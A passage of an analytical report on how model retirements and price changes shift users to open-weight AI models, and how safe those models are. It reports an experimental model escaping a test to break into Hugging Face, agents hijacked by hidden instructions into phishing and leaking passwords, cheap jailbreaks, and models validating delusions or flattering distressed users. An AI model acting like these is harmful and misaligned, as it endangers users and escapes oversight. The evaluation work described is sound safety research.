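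Lisk's study is the most direct published evidence against the idea that higher prices push users to open-weight models, but it is not strong. Prices for individual models hardly ever changed in the data, so Lisk had to use average prices for groups of models, which also change when customers switch models within a group. The method assumes that open-weight and closed models form two separate families, although it lets the data determine how separate they are. The data also end in February 2026. OpenRouter says that only a few companies had models good enough for demanding agents in January and February, and that open-weight models caught up later in the year. Customers may now find it much easier to switch between open-weight and closed models.

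### What happened when closed models got cheaper

If customers had been moving to open-weight models because closed ones were expensive, the price cuts between July and October should have slowed or reversed the shift.

From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers could buy GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra at half price. OpenAI also cut its list prices on July 30, so for most of that period Luna cost 90% less than at launch and Terra 60% less. Sol, the flagship, stayed at full price until August 17, which made this an unusually clear test of how price affects use. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that average daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only about 10% for Sol.

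Luna and Terra's combined share of all tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Of that 7.1-point gain, 5.3 points came from other companies and most of the rest came from OpenAI's other models. A cheap model from a provider with strong safeguards can thus attract a lot of work from competitors within days. OpenRouter doesn't report how much of the gain came from open-weight models. Use of Anthropic's models fell during the period, so some of the gain may have been a move from one closed model to another. All three GPT-5.6 models had been available for less than three weeks when the discounts began, so some of the growth would have happened anyway.

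The half-price offer ended on August 14, and both models' prices doubled. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the offer, only about 32% used them again over the next six days. But the remaining customers together used more tokens than everyone had before, with average daily use up 38% from the offer period. Whether the price rise seems to have reduced use therefore depends on whether one counts customers or tokens.

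Across the market as a whole, the open-weight share didn't fall:

| Period in 2025–26 | OpenRouter | Vercel | What happened to prices and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of December 1 | 31% | | |
| April | | 11% | Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku |
| June | 69% | 29% | Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| July | | 36% | OpenAI cut Luna's price at the end of the month |
| August | | 56% | DeepSeek raised its flagship prices |
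| September and October | | | OpenAI and Anthropic launched much cheaper small models |
| Week of November 9 | 73% | | |
| Week of November 23 | 78% | | |

Tunguz's June figure for OpenRouter covers only the models named in a snapshot from early that month, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The open-weight share on Vercel more than doubled over a period that included the first price cut, from 28.4% on June 24 to a record 62% on August 22. On OpenRouter the shift probably slowed. Customers there used 0.45 open-weight tokens for every closed one in December, about 2.2 in June and 3.5 in late November. The price cuts could be one reason for the slowdown. Another could be that many of the jobs best suited to open-weight models had already moved.

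The months before the cuts fit the displacement view better. Between April and June, Anthropic and Google withdrew some of their cheapest models, the average price on Vercel rose, and the open-weight share there nearly tripled. Google led Vercel in token volume in April, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. By July, DeepSeek had overtaken it and gained most of the share that Google lost. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1, and its replacements cost at least three times as much. If retirements and higher prices displaced a lot of work anywhere, it was most likely in this shift from Google to DeepSeek.

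Open-weight models grew faster in the summer, after cheap closed models returned, than in the spring, when prices were high. High prices don't explain the summer's growth, and whatever does might also explain the spring's. The totals also don't show whether the customers who stopped using Gemini were the ones who started using DeepSeek.

Chu reports that DeepSeek significantly increased the API prices of its latest flagship models in mid-August. Its models still led OpenRouter's rankings in October, which suggests that price is not the only reason people use them. However, the top-ranked model was the cheap V4.1 Flash, which the increase may not have affected much.

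The test isn't decisive, for three reasons. First, Tunguz (2026) lists several big open-weight releases in mid-July, including Kimi K3 and Thinking Machines' Inkling, about two weeks before OpenAI's first cut, so the open-weight share might have grown even more without the price cuts. Second, the deepest cuts applied to small models, while large closed models remained much more expensive than DeepSeek's. Third, a company that has already paid to adapt its software to DeepSeek has little reason to pay again to switch back to a closed model, so a price rise in May could have displaced customers whom a price cut in October didn't win back. The test is evidence against the idea that open-weight use rises and falls with the price of the cheapest closed model, but it can't rule out lasting displacement of some customers.

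### Weekly rankings can mislead

News reports often use OpenRouter's public rankings to follow the market from week to week. These reports can mislead because they add up only the top-ranked models.

In the week ending November 22, for instance, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion tokens and the three American ones processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Other models processed the remaining 80 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. The Chinese total was 6.7% lower than a week earlier and the American total almost 30% higher, which looks like the recovery expected from the price cuts. But OpenRouter's full count shows the open-weight share rising from 73% to 78% between the weeks of November 9 and November 23. The two sets of figures may differ because not all Chinese models are open-weight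 and not all open-weight models are Chinese, but it is more likely that some models had moved in or out of the top nine.

The same problem can exaggerate the growth of Chinese models. Chu reports that in the week of October 5 to 11, use of Chinese models rose by 51% and use of American models rose by 17%, while total use rose by less than 4%. For all three figures to be right, use of the models outside the tally must have fallen by about 26 trillion tokens in a week. It is much more likely that a model entered the tally and its existing use was counted as growth.

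Usage just after a new release or during a giveaway is also weak evidence of what customers will do when they have to pay. Tencent's newly launched Hy4 Flash was already fourth in the November ranking. When some apps offered an xAI model free in late 2025, many ordinary consumers began using it, and the share of xAI's use that went to programming fell sharply.

### Better models, data control and access

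In 2025, Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models about 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured ability. Yet open-weight models consistently had less than 30% of tokens, and their share had been falling since August. Because this price gap already existed in 2025, it can't by itself explain why the share more than doubled in 2026.

Open-weight models seem to have become good enough for agents just as agents were becoming the largest users of tokens, which is OpenRouter's own explanation for the move. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives it some support. In September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in about four months, but it promotes open-source AI, and other estimates are longer. In May, the US government's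 Center for AI Standards and Innovation put Chinese models about eight months behind. Either delay may be unimportant to a company that needs a model to sort files all day.

Once an open-weight model can do a job well enough, its low price becomes a reason to use it. An agent that needs billions of tokens may be affordable only at that price. On this account, cheap open-weight models were used for work that would hardly have existed at closed models' prices, so that work didn't move from closed models.

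Not all open-weight models are much cheaper than closed ones. Tunguz calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less. Customers who choose the more expensive open-weight models probably have reasons besides price.

Control over data is one such reason, but it can't explain much of the growth on OpenRouter or Vercel, because customers who want to keep documents on their own machines don't send them through a router to another company's servers. Companies that moved for this reason are missing from these figures, so the figures may understate how much control over data matters.

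Limits on access to American models more plausibly explain the timing. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed customers that they could lose a leading model overnight, and more than half of OpenRouter's use already came from outside the United States in 2025. Some customers may have set up an open-weight model as a backup, which routers make easy by letting developers name one in advance. However, the open-weight model that gained the most was DeepSeek's small, cheap Flash, an odd replacement for Anthropic's most expensive model. Flash also kept growing long after Fable 5 returned.

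### Companies that moved and companies that stayed

Lindy's move to DeepSeek shows how strongly a lower price can influence a company's choice of model. Crivello said the move saves the company millions, according to The Decoder, so even an expensive migration pays for itself quickly. Whether Anthropic could win Lindy back by cutting prices depends on which model it makes cheaper. A cheaper Haiku would help only if it could run Lindy's assistant well enough.

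Many other businesses respond to high bills by switching to a cheaper closed model. Ara Kharazian, the Ramp economist quoted earlier, told Fortune that companies are setting defaults that steer employees away from the most expensive models, and are increasingly using OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet instead. Even among the 1% of firms that use AI most intensively, spending had begun to taper off, at about $7,200 per employee per month. These firms are cutting costs without leaving the companies whose safeguards they already use.

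Ramp's data also suggest that cheaper tokens are letting businesses do more with AI. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, found that token use on Ramp's panel grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold. As on OpenRouter, much of the work now going to cheap models may be new rather than moved from more expensive ones.

This means that price rises probably displace a small share of users (*m* in the earlier formula) among ordinary businesses. The share may be larger among companies like Lindy, which sell an AI product and spend much of their budget on tokens.

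### How to measure displacement

Router customers are a poor guide to how most people respond to prices, because they probably switch models more readily than a typical business would. They have chosen a service whose main attraction is that it makes switching easy, often by replacing one name in their code. Vercel found that its high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average, whereas Demirer and colleagues found that most firms stick to one. Kedrosky points out that OpenRouter's users are mostly developers and others keen to try the latest models.

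OpenRouter's figures also leave out large parts of the market. In late 2025, OpenRouter handled more than 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone averaged 8.6 trillion, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a16z's summary of the joint study. Yicai Global notes that the figures exclude companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that people run on their own machines. So they don't cover the people who lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT or anyone who now runs a downloaded model with no outside safeguards.

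Natural experiments with prices are also rare, because closed models' prices seldom change after launch. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the list prices of 421 paid models daily for the 90 days to November 19. It found 732 changes, but 97% were on open-weight models, where several hosts compete to offer the same weights. Only 6% of closed models changed price. Customers of closed models usually face a new price when the provider retires one model and offers another, so it is hard to separate the effect of price from that of retirement.

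The best evidence would come from following the same customers over time. OpenRouter or Vercel could take the accounts that relied on Gemini 2.0 Flash in April and record what each used in September. To see how many would have moved anyway, they could also track similar accounts whose cheap closed model stayed on sale. The companies should report the difference between the two groups by customer as well as by token, and separate agents from people, because one large agent could otherwise determine the result.

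Claude 3 Haiku's retirement allows another comparison, because Anthropic shut the model down on its own API in April but Google Cloud customers kept it until August. If the retirement pushed customers to open-weight models, those on Anthropic's API should have started moving about four months before those on Google Cloud. Anthropic can see which customers stopped using Claude but usually not where they went, so it would need to survey them or share data with a cloud host.

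The next opportunity is January 14, 2027, when OpenAI will retire GPT-4o mini and three other models on its API. GPT-5.4 nano will remain available until April, so its users could serve as the comparison group. The recommended replacement for GPT-4o mini costs less, so customers who leave OpenAI at that point can't be leaving because of a higher list price. A router that recorded their choices could estimate how many customers a retirement displaces without a rise in list price.

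## Are the models people move to less safe?

Popular open-weight models give more help to people planning cyberattacks than the best-protected closed models do. The gap between open and closed models is much smaller in how well they respond to people in emotional distress, and several open-weight models did better than Claude in a recent test of 25 models.

Ideally, one test would cover a retired model, its successor and the models that departing users choose. Researchers have usually tested only two of the three. They have also studied GPT-4o far more than the cheap models whose retirement raised customers' bills.

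### GPT-4o and its successors

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 from that October. Psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors rated the models' answers in conversations that OpenAI had chosen because models often handle them badly. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer in those about suicide or self-harm, and 42% fewer to users who seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. These differences are large enough to take seriously, even though the raters agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time and OpenAI was testing its own product.

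The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got the opposite result with an earlier version of GPT-5. It sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. According to Futurism, GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 answers and GPT-4o in 52, a difference that could be chance. DIGIT reported that GPT-5 also encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, which is too large a difference to be chance. OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect its October improvements.

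Both results may be right, because GPT-5 changed a lot between them. On OpenAI's automated test of hard mental-health conversations, the October version responded as the company wanted 92% of the time, and the August version only 27%. OpenAI gives no score for GPT-4o on that test. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, in August 2025, it may therefore have moved hundreds of millions of people to a model that was no safer for those in distress. OpenAI had a much stronger case for calling the successor an upgrade when it removed GPT-4o again in February 2026.

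An outside comparison found a smaller improvement. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, a small successor. A clinical psychologist wrote the scenarios, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Crisis detection rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5 mini, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. The differences were larger in some scenarios. When a child disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for noticing the danger in the early messages, while GPT-5 mini's score never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5 mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o for its advice to someone having panic attacks. Scores for empathy hardly differed, although many protesters had complained that the newer models lacked it.

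*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is one of the few studies that tested both the ChatGPT app and the API. A simulated user held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 from 14 starting points, such as conspiracy theories and manic ideas. Two people graded each of the 1,120 turns. In the app, GPT-5 flattered users less and reinforced fewer delusions than GPT-4o, though it still did both fairly often. The API results were very different from the app results, and they changed when the researchers repeated the test two months later.

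ChatGPT switched sensitive conversations to safer models, so subscribers who kept GPT-4o had some of the successor's protection. Those who followed GPT-4o to the API lost that protection unless their new app did something similar. In the earlier formula, r_dest could therefore be higher than r_old even though these users were still talking to GPT-4o.

### How the alternatives respond to distress

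Some of GPT-4o's users tried Gemini or Grok instead. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) suggests neither was safer for someone with delusions. Human raters assessed how five models responded after the same escalating delusional conversation. The models fell into two distinct groups, with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast in the high-risk group alongside GPT-4o.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of newer models but left out GPT-4o. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they listed and weighted about ten criteria for a good reply, such as naming a suitable crisis line. The researchers checked three AI models' judgments against those of clinicians, then used the models to judge which criteria each reply met.

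| Model | Type | Weighted criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | Closed | 88.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | Open-weight | 80.6% |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Open-weight | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 76.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed, small tier | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 71.4% |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 69.7% |
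| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 68.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open-weight | 63.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Open-weight | 41.2% |

By this measure, an app that switched from Luna to DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money would lose three points, while one that switched to it from Claude Sonnet 5 would gain nearly two. Heroku's customers may have done worse if they followed its advice to replace Chinese models with gpt-oss-120b, which scored well below later versions of two models that Heroku retired.

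The scores are a limited guide to safety. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, and Muse Spark 1.2 wrote more than twice as much as the typical model. When the researchers adjusted for length, it fell from first to seventh. They also found only weak evidence that clinicians would prefer to send higher-scoring replies. Missed criteria were often details. When models recognised a crisis, they left out at least one recommended resource or safety step 35% of the time, but in a sample of those conversations, they still offered some route to human help 94.5% of the time.

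One of the most worrying results came from Claude Fable 5, a closed model, which returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts, probably because of a filter. The rate was 34% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but under 1% when the user disclosed a suicide plan. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. The rate fell to 1.7% in Fable 5.1.

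A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored those blanks from Fable 5 as safe. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) also found in *Risk and Refusal* that refusing to engage with a suicidal user can be a safety failure. But when they suppressed refusals in open-weight models, the models engaged more without reliably becoming safer. So a distressed person who avoids ChatGPT's guardrails by switching to a model that refuses less won't necessarily get better support.

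The gap between open and closed models was much wider in a study of delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and users whose distress gradually worsened. It paired each conversation in which the user held a delusional belief with one in which the user had the same distress but no delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 validated the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53% to 61%.

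Aquilina and colleagues chose fairly old or small open-weight models, so their results are weak evidence about Kimi or DeepSeek. The results are more relevant to the teenager in Geist's example, because an ordinary laptop can run a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models could recognise distress, but often failed to direct the user to help once the user had explained the distress as part of a spiritual mission or a conspiracy.

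Other tests also show large differences among open-weight models. In August 2025, The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported a safety score of 22.4 out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and more than 86 for GPT-5. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b was noted for its blunt replies to delusional claims. However, a single ranking is not enough for choosing a model. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well on the author's own test of responses to psychotic users.

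### Companion apps and minors

People who lose a favorite chatbot might move to dedicated companion apps, but neither DistressBench nor Aquilina and colleagues tested any. Much of the evidence about these apps comes from incidents. Character.AI banned users under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Keeman and Keeman cite a 2025 study in which companion chatbots on several platforms routinely ignored users' explicit refusals and continued with sexual or harassing content.

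A specialised app can also be more cautious than a general assistant. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions to several models and to Ash, a therapy app, and counted how often each answered directly:

| Model or app | Average rate of direct answers |
|---|---|
| Ash | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22% |
| Kimi K2 | 27% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models answered directly more often than any of these, so the successor was less cautious here than the other models users might move to. A direct answer isn't always harmful, though, because some questions about suicide are requests for facts that could help someone support a friend.

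Rein and colleagues found almost no difference between models' scores in conversations with minors and with adults. Only two of the 25 models had a significant gap, of about three points, and both did better with adults. But they used much the same criteria for both groups, so they couldn't tell whether an answer that suited an adult was also right for a child. Even if a downloaded model answers well, a 15-year-old who moves to it from ChatGPT loses any age checks and parental oversight that the app offered.

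Long conversations may be a bigger problem than a model's age. Rein and colleagues also had people try to get Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to break the study's rules over about 40 exchanges. It did so in 18 of 20 conversations, most often by agreeing with someone in crisis, and in ten by encouraging emotional dependence. Google recommended this model as the replacement for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The study didn't test the older model, which might have done better or worse, but a business that builds a companion app on the newer one can't assume that Google's training will be enough to prevent these failures.

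### Refusals and malicious instructions

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek against the American models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

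CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running leading American models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

In that evaluation, GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model to achieve the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A customer who had switched to DeepSeek to save money might have paid more for a less secure model.

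Chinese models have since improved. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on the model. When CAISI developed new attacks automatically, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak.

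But GLM-5.2 helped freely when the malicious purpose was less obvious. It never refused in ten tasks that required an agent to turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a similar result with Kimi K3 later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks.

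CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But FAR.AI, an independent research nonprofit, has found similar weaknesses. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. Refusing direct requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse someone determined to misuse it.

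Because users can remove a downloaded model's trained refusals, CAISI treats its results as showing the least that a malicious user could get.

### Closed models differ too

Moving from one closed model to another can also mean much weaker safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. The cost was under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For xAI's Grok 4.5, it was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

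A user who leaves Claude for Grok therefore keeps a closed model but may lose most of the protection against deliberate misuse. Still, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones in tests by UK AISI, where Davies works, though the team eventually broke every model it tried.

The cheapest closed models also vary. F5, which sells protection against such attacks, scores models on how well they resist them. In May 2026, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 98.3. In another monthly comparison that year, GPT-5.4 nano's score fell from 91.5 to 74.7, and the scores of three versions of the open-weight Qwen3.5 fell to between 73.3 and 77.6.

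Haiku 4.5 was the safest of these choices for a customer who lost Claude 3 Haiku that spring, but also the most expensive. GPT-5.4 nano cost far less but was only about as resistant to attack as Qwen3.5. DistressBench, CAISI's safeguard tests and FAR.AI's ranking all leave out Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they can't show whether Haiku 4.5 is safer than Claude 3 Haiku was, or whether customers who accepted the recommended replacements moved to safer models.

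### What hosts and businesses can add

CAISI tested American models with the filters the public gets, but ran Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters. That comparison is fair for someone who downloads a model and runs it unchanged, but it may not be for a company like Lindy, whose American host can add its own protection. CAISI warns that the same models might do better or worse on a commercial service.

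*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of attacks on open-weight models, advises businesses to add filters that check the whole conversation and to monitor for unusual activity. Ubicloud, a cloud company that tested open-weight models against Claude Opus 4.8, found cases where a model refused in its visible answer but included the forbidden material in its recorded reasoning. A business that shows customers this reasoning, or stores it where an attacker could read it, needs to filter it as well as the answer. Ubicloud has an interest in this finding because it proposes an extra layer of protection as the remedy.

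Some instructions from the business can also help. Aquilina and colleagues tried seven ways of adding safety guidance. Telling models to assess the user's distress before replying didn't stop them from validating delusions, but telling them to look for delusional beliefs and then plan an appropriate response made this less common. The models most likely to validate delusions were also unreliable at detecting them, so a business using one might need a better model to do the checking.

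For some organisations, hosting a model themselves is safer overall. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) that healthcare and finance companies are among those most interested in open-weight models, because they need to keep data on their own systems. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company, where a breach or a change of policy could expose them. The hospital gives up outside monitoring, but its staff are unlikely to be the people it is meant to catch.

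Closed models have also caused serious incidents. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safeguards made them refuse to analyze some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

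Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". An agent that can't send email or spend money can do little damage if someone hijacks it, whichever model it runs on. A business that moves to a less secure model can offset some of the added risk by giving its agent fewer permissions.

### Whose move matters

Most of the companies in Kulp's article are considering open-weight models for routine work. SmartBear, which makes software tools, is testing them for tasks such as choosing the next step in an automated workflow. Weaker refusals make little difference there, because the work doesn't involve requests for help building weapons or customers confiding in the model.

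Hijacking can still make such a move risky. An invoice comes from outside the company and could contain hidden instructions. A model that only sorts invoices would probably misfile one at worst, but if it can also approve payments or read the finance department's email, an attacker could use it to steal money or data. The company's own good intentions don't prevent this, so a business should care more about a model's resistance to hijacking than about its refusals.

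A much smaller number of distressed people could account for more of the harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, the lower estimate of GPT-4o's remaining users, about 100,000, would include 150 such people. The true number was probably higher, because people who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support were more likely to stay with it. Moving to Claude or Kimi K2.6 might change little for these distressed users, but moving to a small model on a laptop could be dangerous.

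Criminals are the most important users to consider when the concern is harm to other people, and they probably care more about how permissive a model is than about its price. Asking 100 questions, with 1,000 tokens in each question and each answer, would cost $6 at the August list price of Claude Fable 5.1 and about 26 cents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro off-peak. Getting answers instead of refusals is a much stronger reason to switch than saving less than $6.

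FAR.AI expects attackers to try several models until one complies, but this is an argument, and it has no data on what they do. Hugging Face did much the same for a legitimate purpose when the American models refused to help. No one seems to have published a count of where malicious users go after a refusal. AI companies' threat reports can't provide one, because a company can describe the accounts it caught but not what their owners later did on a private machine.

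Price could matter more to someone running large automated attacks. UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in one of their tests of Kimi K3. An attempt that used all of them, nearly all as input, would cost about $1,000 at Fable 5.1's list price and $66 at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's off-peak price, before any discounts. Such an attacker has reason to prefer a model that is both cheap and permissive. But a price rise on a provider's smallest model would have little effect here, since an attacker who needs a powerful agent would rarely have been using that model.

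### How the capability gap affects harm

The best open-weight models are still less capable hackers than the best closed ones, which limits what a malicious user gains by switching. In a test that allowed 100 million tokens, UK AISI and CAISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. On a benchmark that requires models to develop attacks on Chrome's code engine, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

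These figures overstate how much less useful Kimi is to an ordinary attacker than the American models. The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker therefore has to choose between a stronger model whose safeguards may block the work and a weaker one that will attempt it, and the weaker model is more useful if the safeguards do block it.

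Weaker models are also improving quickly. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, whereas GLM-5.2 had averaged only 11 steps a few weeks earlier. The strongest public models succeeded in six or seven of ten. At the prices above, ten attempts on a model as cheap as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost $660, less than a single attempt at Fable's price. Repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company, though, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

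When a model is retired, the best open-weight model available is often more capable than the one the user has lost, because the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated for Chinese models is shorter than most models' time on the market. For example, GPT-4o dates from May 2024, while GLM-5.2 was about as capable in June 2026 as GPT-5.2 had been in December 2025. A malicious user who moved from GPT-4o to GLM-5.2 would have gained a more capable model and escaped OpenAI's monitoring.

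More capable models aren't reliably better for someone in distress. On DistressBench, Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, outscored every Claude, GPT and Gemini model in the test. So a small model could serve a distressed user who can't afford a flagship model well, if its maker has trained it carefully for such conversations.

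## Should providers keep cheap, safeguarded models available?

Providers should probably always offer a cheap, safeguarded model, but it needn't be the old one. A successor at the old price would keep most of the customers who would otherwise leave over cost, and would usually have better safeguards. Keeping the old model available makes more sense for small groups who need that exact model, such as researchers and companies that have fine-tuned it. Many of them could pay for access or apply for it.

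### Longer notice

Longer notice mainly prevents broken software. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of the retirements that Kim studied, and 89% of the migrations away from those models came after the shutdown date. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and only 13% of the migrations away from it came late. Only 27% of late migrations came within a month of the shutdown.

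Across the retirements with a known notice period, doubling the notice was associated with roughly 60% lower odds of a late migration. If that relationship held for Anthropic, giving 180 days' notice instead of 60 would reduce the share of late migrations from 89% to about 65%. However, 97% of migrations from one preview version of GPT-4 were late, despite 183 days' notice.

A firm shutdown date may also matter. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and 23 to 29 developers left each week from February through July, with no rush around either date.

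Longer notice would do less to prevent displacement, since developers who moved early switched providers at least as often as those who moved late. It helps most when a cheaper successor is coming soon. With six months' notice, customers of Anthropic's API could have used Claude 3 Haiku until August 19, 2026. The customer with a million emails a month would have paid about $2,400 extra before Haiku 5.5 came out, instead of $8,400, but Anthropic would have had to serve the old model for four more months.

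Providers can also make their retirement notices harder to miss. Some developers in Kim's data learned of a retirement only when their requests failed, and an emailed warning is no use if the account belongs to a contractor. Kim recommends putting the warning in the API's responses, which would cost very little.

### Long-term support for a fixed version

Makers of operating systems often support selected versions for years, fixing security problems without changing much else. No major AI company seems to offer this kind of support for a general-purpose model, but some cloud hosts provide parts of it.

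Microsoft says it never extends a model's retirement date, but it treats fine-tuned models differently. It plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini until October 1, 2027, eight and a half months after OpenAI switches off those on its own platform. Existing customers can also keep training new versions until at least April 2027. Customers with fine-tuned models have the most work to redo after a retirement, so they may value the extra time most.

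Amazon's extended access is closer to an expensive support plan. AWS's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* lists it at twice the ordinary price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would raise the monthly bill for the million emails from $6,000 to $12,000. Two months of that increase would exceed the $10,000 Lindy spends on re-tuning its prompts for a new model. At the prices in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, DeepSeek V3.2 would do the same work for $990 in Amazon's US regions. Extended access gives customers who can't move yet more time, but its price gives other customers a reason to leave.

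Keeping a model version fixed also limits how far its safeguards can improve, because the provider can't retrain its refusals and can update only the filters and monitoring around it. Those updates may be enough for a model that sorts invoices, but they are less satisfactory for one that flatters people in distress. GPT-4o's users noticed and resented the safeguards that OpenAI added around the model.

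Researchers have the best case for keeping a fixed version of a model available. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* recommends securing lasting access through open alternatives and public investment. It also recommends that researchers plan for a model's retirement when they publish. They could release the model's raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report how it performs, or state that nobody will be able to repeat the study exactly. These steps cost far less than keeping every model running.

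### Paid capacity after retirement

OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. They have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI publishes no price. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which describes reserved capacity on models that are still running, gives a rough idea of the cost. Scale Tier customers buy input and output capacity in units for at least 30 days, and only enterprises can apply.

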